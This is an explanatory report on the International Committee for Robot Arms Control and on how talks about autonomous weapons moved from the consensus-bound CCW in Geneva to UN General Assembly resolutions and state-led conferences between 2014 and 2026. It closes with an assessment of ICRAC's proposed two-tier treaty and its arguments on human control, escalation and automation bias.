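# ICRAC and the Shift of Autonomous Weapons Talks from the CCW to the UN General Assembly and State-Led Conferences

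## What is ICRAC, and why did the Geneva talks stall?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a non-governmental organisation of academics and technical experts who want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Four scholars founded it in 2009. For years its members argued their case in Geneva to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Those parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. After a decade of talks in Geneva had produced a list of principles but no treaty negotiations, ICRAC asked the UN Secretary-General in 2024 to start a forum in the General Assembly, where states vote.

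### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. A loitering munition, for example, is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. If an operator watches the drone's video and picks the vehicle to hit, the drone is not autonomous in this sense. It is autonomous if it compares its sensor data with a stored profile of a tank, such as its outline and heat, and keeps circling until it finds a match to attack. The soldier who launched it chose the area and the kind of target, but not the specific tank, and did not know exactly when or where the drone would strike.

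The 2024 essay *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes this mechanism of sensors and target profiles, and mentions loitering munitions with image recognition in Ukraine. It also concedes that there were then no verified reports of a weapon choosing and attacking a target without human approval. So for most of this period, diplomats were debating weapons that were nearly available but had no documented use.

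The definition depends on what the weapon does, not how it was built. In an April 2018 speech included in ICRAC's *Statements*, Noel Sharkey, then its chair, told delegates that "it does not matter what techniques or computing methods are used" to make the choice of target and the use of force autonomous. By this definition, a crude sensor trigger can qualify as an autonomous weapon, but a sophisticated system that only advises a human does not.

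UN documents usually add the word "lethal" and use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping that word in 2021, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most delegations wanted a wider scope, partly because a weapon that does not kill can still violate international humanitarian law, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

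### The committee and the coalition

Four researchers who had read one another's papers met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them by electronic link: Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology in New York; Noel Sharkey, a roboticist in Sheffield; and Robert Sparrow, an ethicist in Melbourne. *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) explains that they were worried because plans for autonomous weapons had appeared in the roadmaps of all the US forces since the early 2000s, and governments were not discussing the matter with each other.

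Their mission statement called for a discussion of arms control that went well beyond autonomous weapons. It listed a ban on armed autonomous systems, limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled ones, a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space. A year later, 21 participants at a workshop in Berlin signed a more detailed version. The 2009 text is still the group's official mission, though most of what its members have told governments since then concerns only autonomous weapons.

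ICRAC now lists 38 members. Most hold university posts, mainly in Europe and North America, in fields ranging from robotics and machine learning to law and philosophy. Others, such as Richard Moyes of Article 36 in Britain and Wim Zwijnenburg of PAX in the Netherlands, come from campaigning organisations. Asaro chairs the group and Sharkey is emeritus chair. According to ICRAC, every member endorses its mission statement, including the line that machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people. The committee is therefore a group of expert advocates rather than a neutral scientific panel.

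ICRAC is easily confused with the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is a much older and larger humanitarian organisation with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions. ICRAC has no such role and attends UN meetings as one of many non-governmental organisations. Both want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and ICRAC endorses the ICRC's proposal for what the treaty should contain.

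ICRAC is also a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Altmann and colleagues, Moyes, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached the committee early on, and Human Rights Watch followed in February 2012. That October, ICRAC and Human Rights Watch met in New York with Article 36, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, an association of scientists concerned with disarmament, and decided to campaign for a treaty. The coalition launched at the UK Parliament on 23 April 2013 and soon grew much larger than ICRAC. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018) gives its size as 87 organisations in 49 countries. By 2021 the coalition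 had more than 185 organisations in 67 countries.

### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty. It contains general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols that states add to it and join separately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose a new protocol.

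This makes the CCW a natural forum for the subject, and campaigners had an encouraging precedent in its 1995 protocol, which prohibited blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. ICRAC wanted roughly the same for autonomous weapons. But the parties' latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, written shortly before the parties were to decide on a new mandate in November 2026, links the long gap since then to the practice of deciding by consensus. Any state can in effect veto a result, and the texts that survive tend to be the weakest that everyone can accept.

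The CCW parties decide by consensus, so every result depends on the least willing state. On autonomous weapons, the least willing states included some of the strongest military powers. Consensus alone cannot explain the stall, since the parties also agreed the earlier protocols by consensus.

UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties in March 2025. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong, so negotiations on a CCW protocol would at least include the main military powers. States outside the convention include Iran, North Korea, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kenya, as well as Egypt and Nigeria, which signed it decades ago but never became parties.

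### From the first meeting to the guiding principles

In May 2014, 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which lasted four days. Sharkey debated the technical questions with Ron Arkin, an American roboticist, and Asaro spoke on the morality of letting a machine decide to kill. Five participants (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) called for a ban. Nobody argued hard for the weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel said they might be desirable, and none of the 24 countries that spoke about next steps objected to continuing. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, declared the first part of that mission complete because states were now discussing the issue. The next aim was a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it).

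States found it easy to agree to talks, which committed them to nothing. At the end of 2016, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which began work in 2017. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" about options for dealing with the weapons. The group could therefore discuss a treaty but had no authority to negotiate one, and it too worked by consensus.

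On 29 August 2018, Sharkey presented ICRAC's objections to the CCW group, which concerned the law of war, human dignity and global security, and urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument the following year. He then left his script. In the transcript published by ICRAC (2018), he says he is speaking as a scientist and not a diplomat, and tells the room that some of those present have an interest in "slowing down the move towards a ban" while they continue developing the weapons. He asks the others not to be "fooled or bullied" by such tactics or by endless refinement of definitions.

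Sharkey named no state and offered no evidence about motive, but the session was consistent with what he said about the pace. *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, describes how the 88 states present approved their report at 1.15 in the morning, after the meeting should have ended. The report's only recommendation was to continue under the existing mandate. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that publishes daily reports from such meetings, blamed five countries and asked whether supporters of a treaty should turn to the General Assembly or some other forum.

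ICRAC did not yet take that step. In November 2018 Roser Martínez Quirante, a Spanish legal scholar, spoke for the committee at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. In the text that ICRAC (2018) released, she asked the convention to lay the foundations for an international treaty with the main purpose of preventively banning autonomous weapons. She based this on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a grave harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Her request went further than that of ICRAC's founders, who had wanted a discussion in 2009, and she made it to a forum that had just declined to begin negotiating.

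The parties instead produced eleven guiding principles, which the experts worked out in 2018 and 2019. The principles say that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that some degree of human-machine interaction must keep that use lawful. States that disagreed on nearly everything else accepted these principles. But the principles leave open how much control a human must have over a particular attack, and a treaty would depend on the answer.

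### The review conference of 2021

In 2019 the parties widened the group's mandate a little, so that it could consider whether the existing rules needed clarifying or developing. The main test was the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The group met for 20 days that year, more than in any previous year. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, tried to turn the principles into recommendations.

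Bruun's account of why this failed is the fullest, and it shows that delegations disagreed about law as well as procedure. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that the law of war requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that giving some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel, the United States and others would not accept the phrase. Russia thought existing law was sufficient, while the United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct. Delegations moved some way towards agreeing on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate the others, but they did not agree on which weapons belonged in each tier.

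The chair proposed a political declaration and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or something less, but even this did not win consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* recounts that a draft report had included a mandate to "negotiate an instrument", and that a small group of states, including the United States, Britain, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to remove it on the last day of the December session. The experts then sent the question to the review conference without a recommendation.

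The conference ended on 17 December without a negotiating mandate. Acheson (2021) reported from Geneva, in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, that delegates received a "compromise" text without the mandate after closed-door consultations. The parties gave the experts ten more days in 2022, if funding allowed, to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, again by consensus.

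It is hard to establish which states blocked the mandate because a consensus decision leaves no roll call, so outsiders have to rely on speeches and on what diplomats tell them. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible, whereas The Japan Times (2021) listed Japan and the United States first. The United States appears in every account and Russia in most.

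Human Rights Watch observed that the states blocking progress were investing heavily in military applications of AI. This fits the motives Sharkey alleged in 2018, but it fits equally well with those governments' own explanation, that the weapons may have military and humanitarian benefits and that regulation would be premature.

Support for a treaty was broad and had grown a great deal from five countries in 2014, though it was less firm than the campaign's language suggests. Campaigners spoke of a majority, but Human Rights Watch could name only 40 countries that had individually called for new law, including China, which supported a ban only on use. Five of the 40 (Egypt, Ghana, Namibia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) do not belong to the CCW, which then had 125 parties. The majority depends on also counting countries covered by statements from regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. India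 belongs to that movement but opposed a negotiating mandate.

The discussions continued and became more practical. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that at the first GGE session of 2023, the Swiss delegation saw a shift from terminology to "concrete and operationalizable concepts of control or involvement". But the group still had no mandate to negotiate. Dozens of states wanted new law, but under the CCW's consensus rule, any one party could block them from starting to draft it there.

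## What did the conferences and General Assembly resolutions produce?

By the end of 2022, the states that wanted a treaty could not start drafting one in Geneva, so several governments began hosting their own conferences, and a group led by Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote and none has a veto. The group began with a joint statement, which 70 states delivered in October 2022 to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. Over the next four years, the conferences produced regional declarations supporting a treaty, and the Assembly passed three resolutions, commissioned a report and held two days of talks. None of this opened treaty negotiations, and in each resolution the Assembly pointed states back to the CCW.

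### The regional conferences

Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference on 23 and 24 February 2023. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Members of the Caribbean Community issued a similar declaration at a meeting in Trinidad and Tobago on 5 and 6 September 2023. Members of the West African bloc ECOWAS made a similar call in the Freetown Communiqué, at a conference hosted by Sierra Leone on 17 and 18 April 2024. Two other meetings, in Luxembourg on 25 and 26 April 2023 and in the Philippines for Indo-Pacific countries on 13 and 14 December 2023, were mainly for discussion.

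The regional declarations are not binding, but they made support for a treaty easier to count. In 2021 the campaigners' claim of a majority had rested partly on statements by large blocs, some of whose members disagreed. A communiqué from a regional conference on this subject is better evidence of what the participating governments wanted. The conferences also gave a say to countries outside the CCW, such as Nigeria, which belongs to ECOWAS. They added supporters but did not reduce the opposition. None of the states that outsiders blamed for blocking the Geneva mandate in 2021 belongs to any of the three groups that issued declarations.

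Some state-led meetings worked towards voluntary norms for military AI in general, which is closer to what the United States had wanted in Geneva than to what ICRAC wanted. The Netherlands and South Korea organised a summit of this kind on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and South Korea hosted a second in September 2024.

### The appeal for a treaty by 2026

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed to states to negotiate new law on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots quotes Guterres's call on them "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". This gave campaigners a deadline to hold governments to, but neither Guterres nor Spoljaric could open treaty negotiations or oblige any state to join them.

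The date was far too early. In August 2026, with four months left, the UN and the ICRC were still asking for talks on a treaty to begin. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", and Spoljaric again called for a legally binding instrument.

### Resolution 78/241, clause by clause

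The First Committee, on which every member state sits, votes on disarmament drafts some weeks before the full Assembly does. Austria and a group of 43 states introduced a draft on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2023. The First Committee approved it on 1 November, and the full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). It was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

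The effect of each provision in a General Assembly resolution depends partly on its verb. What the Assembly "decides" about its own agenda or meetings takes effect, and the Secretary-General writes the reports it "requests", but states are free to ignore what it "calls upon" them to do.

In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that autonomous weapons systems are subject to international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law. Mentioning human rights law widened the subject, since delegates in Geneva had argued mainly about the law of war. The Assembly also concedes to governments that see benefits in the technology that it "could, inter alia, help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". The dangers it names are an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and the spread of the weapons, including to armed groups.

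Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. Geneva thus remained the main channel.
2. It requests the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and to write a "substantive report" for the next session, with the views in an annex. The questions cover humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, and the role of humans in the use of force.
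3. It asks the Secretary-General to invite views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry as well. This was the opening that ICRAC used in 2024 to ask for a forum in the Assembly.
4. It puts "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the next session.

The resolution's last paragraph is its shortest and perhaps had the most effect. It put the subject on the General Assembly's 2024 agenda without another argument over whether it belonged there, and each resolution since has put the same item on the next year's agenda. The resolution does not mention negotiations or a legally binding instrument. It also does not define the weapons it covers or specify how much control a human must have over them.

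The First Committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. The United States voted in favour, while China, Iran and Israel abstained. The full Assembly vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Niger switched from voting against to abstaining, and ten fewer states took part.

Russia and India objected chiefly that the CCW group was the proper forum and that a second track would duplicate or weaken its work. The resolution's first operative paragraph largely answers this objection by naming the CCW group as the main channel. Their worry still had some basis, because a report and a standing agenda item give states a second place to raise the matter, and some of the resolution's supporters wanted that.

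Of the two forums, countries outside the CCW could vote only in the General Assembly. Egypt, one of these countries, voted for the draft resolution. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), its representative told the committee afterwards that no decision to kill or injure people should be left entirely to an algorithm.

### Vienna, April 2024

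Austria hosted the largest of the conferences in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. It drew 144 states, more than belong to the CCW, and over 1,000 participants. Panels covered the technology and the legal, ethical and security questions that the Assembly had put to governments a few months earlier.

The conference ended with a chair's summary in which Austria reported strong convergence on the two-tier approach, including a ban on weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable. The summary also affirmed a commitment to work urgently towards an international legal instrument.

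A chair's summary is the host's own account of a discussion. Delegations do not negotiate it line by line or vote on it, so it creates no obligations, and a state's presence in Vienna is not evidence that it agreed with what Austria wrote. The attendance of 144 states therefore shows interest in the subject but not support for a treaty.

### The Secretary-General's report and resolution 79/62

In the summer of 2024, Guterres delivered the report that the Assembly had requested. The Assembly responded with resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted on 2 December 2024. In it the Assembly welcomed the "high number of submissions" and noted a "broadly shared view" that states should address the problem "with utmost urgency". It recorded only "a wide range of views" on what they should do. The request for submissions and the report confirmed agreement on urgency, which was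 already fairly clear from the 2023 vote, and put governments' positions on record in one place.

Several of the operative paragraphs are about the CCW. A year earlier, its parties had given the experts in Geneva a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could now work on the contents of an agreement but not say whether it would be a treaty. The Assembly called on them to finish as soon as possible, "preferably by the end of 2025", and encouraged countries outside the convention to join it or attend as observers.

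The new element was two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. The sponsors worded the decision carefully to address the objection that the consultations would duplicate the Geneva talks. They had to take place "in full complementarity with" the work in Geneva and, if possible, after a meeting of the experts there, whose chair would brief the Assembly. But states could also discuss proposals and aspects of the report that the experts had not yet covered in detail. That left room for subjects such as human rights and regional stability, which fit less easily into a convention on the law of war.

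The preamble went further than the operative part. It noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations of a legally binding instrument" along two-tier lines. It also reaffirmed the Assembly's role in international peace and security, citing its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". Of all the resolutions so far, this one comes closest to claiming that autonomous weapons fall within the Assembly's remit as much as the CCW's. But it only "notes" the call for a treaty, without endorsing it.

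### Two days in New York

Ninety-six states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Every UN member and observer state could take part, and the resolution also gave the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry "full participation". In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots had welcomed the consultations as the first such talks to include all states.

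Attendance was respectable for an informal meeting, but although every state was invited, only half of the UN's members came, fewer than belong to the CCW. The Assembly had asked participants to consider a report and improve understanding of the issues, but had given them no text to negotiate and no power to recommend one. They also had only two days, while the experts in Geneva spent 20 days on the subject in 2021 alone. The consultations showed that the Assembly could host a discussion of autonomous weapons open to all states, but not whether it would be better than the CCW at drafting rules.

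### Back towards the CCW

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Assembly noted the May consultations "with appreciation" and encouraged states to conduct "further exchanges", but it scheduled none. Supporters of a separate process in New York might have expected it to extend the consultations.

In 2025 the Assembly made other changes in the same direction. It dropped the passage about its own role and near-universal membership, and the clause acknowledging the state-led conferences. It also noted the Secretary-General's calls to "commence" negotiations, rather than to "conclude" them as in 2024, and his remark that the work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction".

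In exchange, the word "negotiations" moved from the preamble into the operative part for the first time. The Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The phrase sets no date and does not specify a treaty, but it gives the Geneva talks a purpose that was not stated in their own mandate.

Progress in Geneva probably explains much of this turn. The Dutch chair of the experts had been revising a "rolling text", a draft of the elements, from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025 that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin them "within the CCW". Governments that had gone to New York because the Geneva talks had stalled now had a reason to press their case in Geneva again. By September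 2026, more than 70 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations.

On 29 October 2026, a few weeks before the CCW's review conference, the First Committee approved a draft resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The draft asks the CCW itself to move to negotiations.

### What the votes show

| Text | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
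| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution 78/241 | 164, 5, 8 (1 November 2023) | 152, 4, 11 (22 December 2023) | Views of states and others, and a report by the Secretary-General |
| Resolution 79/62 | 161, 3, 13 (5 November 2024) | 166, 3, 15 (2 December 2024) | Two days of consultations in New York; CCW experts to finish, preferably by the end of 2025 |
| Resolution 80/57 | 156, 5, 8 (6 November 2025) | 164, 6, 7 (1 December 2025) | CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
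| 2026 draft | 163, 5, 9 (29 October 2026) | Not yet clear | CCW to advance to negotiations |

Campaigners tend to report the number of votes in favour, which varies with attendance. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, for example, explains that the total rose from 161 to 166 in 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted in favour at the second stage. Support as a share of the states voting has hardly changed, staying between 90 and 93 per cent in all seven votes.

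The Assembly's majority held, but the opposition changed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the six states that voted against resolution 80/57: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States, which has the world's largest military budget, had voted for the first resolution in 2023, a mild text only slightly weaker than the 2025 one. Israel had abstained in 2023. India voted against the 2023 resolution but neither opposed the 2025 one nor abstained. China abstained in both years.

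The resolutions also won a large majority more easily because their demands were so modest. At the same meeting in December 2025, the Assembly demanded that states keep human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. That resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain and France voted against it. The comparison is rough, because nuclear weapons divide the Assembly on any question, but it suggests that the 164 states that voted for further work on autonomous weapons would not necessarily all support a treaty restricting them.

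The 2026 draft comes closest to testing this because it explicitly calls for negotiations, and it won as large a majority in the First Committee as before. But it calls for them in the CCW, where any party can block them. The CCW's parties met in November and agreed to continue their work. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

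It is not yet clear whether the full Assembly has voted on the draft. The Assembly has begun to adopt the First Committee's texts from this session, including a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology that passed on 4 December, Beijing time, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In 2025 the Assembly dealt with more than 60 of the committee's texts in a single meeting, so the vote on autonomous weapons has either already taken place or is probably close.

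## What treaty does ICRAC want, and do its reasons hold?

The General Assembly has voted on where states should discuss autonomous weapons but has not decided what a treaty should contain. ICRAC submitted its views on 24 May 2024, in response to the request in resolution 78/241. The text, about two pages long, appears in the annex to the Secretary-General's report. ICRAC wants to ban three kinds of autonomous weapon and to allow the others only against military equipment and installations, under tight limits. Most of this follows the ICRC's proposal, but ICRAC wants more human control and a treaty that covers more systems.

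### The terms of the treaty

ICRAC would prohibit autonomous weapons that:

1. operate in ways, or have effects, that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain;
2. cannot be used with meaningful human control;
3. are designed to target human beings.

Like ICRAC, the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. ICRAC goes further by also seeking a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* treats human control as a principle to guide the drafting, which the treaty need not state as a requirement.

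All other autonomous weapons would be legal but restricted. ICRAC wants limits on the time, space, scope and scale of their operations and on the situations in which armed forces use them, though it gives no figures. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is more specific and would cap the number of attacks a weapon can make and confine its use to places without civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

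ICRAC's strictest limit would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Under the law of war, other objects can become lawful targets through their location, purpose or use, such as a hotel while troops are living in it. Attacks on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, would always require human judgement. The ICRC's reason for this limit is that the user has to judge the legality of a strike in advance, when activating the weapon. A tank will probably still be a lawful target an hour later, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed may not be, and a sensor could confuse it with a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

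The treaty would also apply outside war, to police, border guards and any other civilian body that automates the use of force. It would cover systems that generate or select targets, even if a person fires the weapon. The ICRC leaves such software out of its proposal.

The draft before the CCW's experts in August 2026 lacked two of these terms. It did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, a limit the chair's text still contained in December 2025. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for both, but called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations even without them. The number of states ready to negotiate on that draft is therefore a poor measure of support for the treaty ICRAC wants.

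### From a ban to two tiers

In 2018, ICRAC asked the CCW for a preventive ban, but by 2024 it wanted a treaty that would permit some autonomous weapons. ICRAC did not explain the change in its submission, but a complete ban is hard to defend under the broad definition it shares with the ICRC. That definition already covers mines, some loitering munitions and the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The United States points out in its own 2024 submission that armed forces have used the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems for decades without legal controversy. These weapons can hit a missile much faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

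The two-tier approach lets navies keep such defences and still bans weapons that target people. But states must agree on a boundary between the tiers, which gives them more definitions to argue about. The United States and six allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea) describe their own draft articles as two-tier. The prohibitions the United States lists from that draft cover weapons designed to target civilians, or whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. They do not include a ban on weapons that target soldiers. A state can therefore support "the two-tier approach" and oppose much of what ICRAC wants.

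### How much control is enough

ICRAC set out its conditions for meaningful human control before it supported two tiers. It presented three conditions to the CCW group in 2018, and Asaro presented them there again in March 2019. The table lists the parts of each condition beside the 2024 version.

| | March 2019 | May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | Full awareness of the target area, its context and the situation, for every attack | The same, at the time of a specific attack |
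| Changes | Ability to notice and react to anything that has changed since planning | Ability to notice and react to changes or unanticipated situations |
| Participation | Active thought in every attack | Active and deliberate participation |
| Time | Enough to consider the target, the need for the attack and the likely or accidental harm | Enough for meaningful control |
| Stopping | A means of quickly suspending or aborting every attack | The means and knowledge to suspend an action quickly |
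| Training | Not listed | Enough training and understanding of the system and its likely actions |

Read literally, these conditions rule out nearly all autonomous weapons. A user who does not know when or where the weapon will strike cannot be fully aware of the target area at the moment of attack or take an active part in the attack. ICRAC's speakers used to say so. In April 2018, Sharkey told the CCW group that a weapon under meaningful human control would no longer be autonomous. Asaro said in 2019 that states that wanted genuine control "would not be using autonomous weapons systems". Both remarks are consistent with a campaign for a complete ban but not with a treaty that has a second tier of permitted weapons.

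The ICRC argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge before launch whether every strike that might follow would be lawful. Limits on area, duration and targets keep the number of possible outcomes small enough for a commander to assess. The person can then control the weapon's effects without controlling the weapon itself at every stage.

ICRAC could adopt this reading, but it would have to give up part of its list. A ship's crew can watch a missile defence system and switch it off, but they have no time to deliberate over each incoming missile. When a munition searches beyond its operator's view, nobody can react to changes. Asaro clearly wants some autonomous targeting to remain legal, since he told the General Assembly's consultations in May 2025 that regulated weapons "would be permitted to target autonomously" against military objects. The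 treaty would then have to require enough awareness at activation to foresee the possible strikes, which is a weaker standard than full awareness during each one.

### Four cases

A munition that homes on military radar is the easiest to permit. Its target is military by nature, and its user can predict fairly well what it will strike if its target profile excludes civilian radars. ICRAC's target rule allows it, within limits on area, time and number of attacks, but ICRAC's control conditions rule it out unless somebody is watching the area when the munition finds a radar.

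The proposed treaty and the US position are furthest apart on drones that attack people who match a profile, such as a heat pattern or a body shape. ICRAC and the ICRC would both ban such a drone, however accurate it was, even if everyone who matched the profile was an enemy soldier. Under the US approach, a commander could use it against soldiers after assessing the likely civilian harm and taking feasible precautions, as long as the commander relied on its sensors in good faith and with due diligence.

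ICRAC would forbid an autonomous weapon to select a bridge that carries both commuters and army convoys, because such a bridge is not military by nature. The ICRC accepts, however, that a bridge can become a lawful target when enemy forces are about to cross it. Under ICRAC's rule, a commander could still decide to destroy a specific bridge at a specific time, after weighing the civilian harm, and send a guided missile to its coordinates. The missile would not count as autonomous because a person chose the target. The rule would therefore do little to reduce an army's ability to attack fixed objects like bridges.

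Software that lists targets for people to approve is harder to classify, because a person formally makes every decision. ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) argues that producing targets faster and on a larger scale makes human judgement impossible or meaningless in practice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose four reviewers each work eight hours a day without a break, for a total of 1,920 minutes. If the software lists 100 targets a day and one person checks each, a reviewer has about 19 minutes per target. If it lists 1,000, a reviewer has under 2 minutes per target, or under 1 minute if two people must check each one.

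Nineteen minutes might be enough to check a radar station but too little for an apartment building, and ICRAC does not set a minimum. An army could also satisfy a rule about time alone by employing 40 reviewers to restore the 19 minutes, but that would not address ICRAC's other objections in the 2025 submission, which concern the information reviewers see. The training data may rest on vague categories such as "affiliates" of an armed group, predictions from past data may fail as a battle changes, and profiling can replace an observed threat with statistical suspicion. A reviewer with plenty of time will still approve the wrong target if the file is wrong and there is nothing else to check it against.

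### Escalation between machines

ICRAC's main security argument is that two sides' weapons could react to each other and start a war that neither government intended. Neither side has the enemy's control programs, so it cannot test its own against them before a crisis. A sensor error could set off an automated attack, the other side's systems might respond, and leaders would have little time to work out what the enemy meant. Each side would also find it difficult to test its own systems. ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) argues that methods to verify military AI do not yet exist, and that each substantial update can break something that worked before.

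The United States calls such fears premature, arguing that responsible states have deployed autonomous weapons for many years without escalation. It adds that the weapons may help to prevent wars, because a defence that stops the first missiles gives a government time to think, and losing an unmanned aircraft kills nobody, which reduces the pressure to retaliate. US military policy requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

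The American record is evidence, but it comes mostly from weapons such as ship and missile defences. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use, and many of these are fixed in place. We can infer little from this record about how two fleets of mobile attack weapons would interact. ICRAC gives no example of escalation between autonomous weapons. Its point about testing is sound and shows that fast escalation is possible, but ICRAC offers no evidence for calling it "likely".

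This argument also doesn't match the treaty. Warships, missiles and radars are military by nature, so ICRAC's target rule would let two navies' autonomous weapons attack each other's ships. Only the limits on scale and the requirement that a person be able to stop the weapon would reduce the danger, and ICRAC gives no detail on either.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop checking it. ICRAC argues that this bias prevents operators from understanding a situation well enough to step in, especially when a system acts quickly. A person in the decision chain may therefore have only what ICRAC calls functional control. In its CCW statements, ICRAC appeals to 30 years of research on how people supervise machines, but the submission cites no experiment and does not estimate how often operators miss a machine's errors.

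The United States accepts that this problem exists but draws a different conclusion. It argues that an operator who controls every part of a weapon, but presses the button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike, exercises hardly any judgement. It therefore rejects "control" as the standard and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the situation. It also argues that automation can improve judgement by relieving people of basic tasks, citing a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

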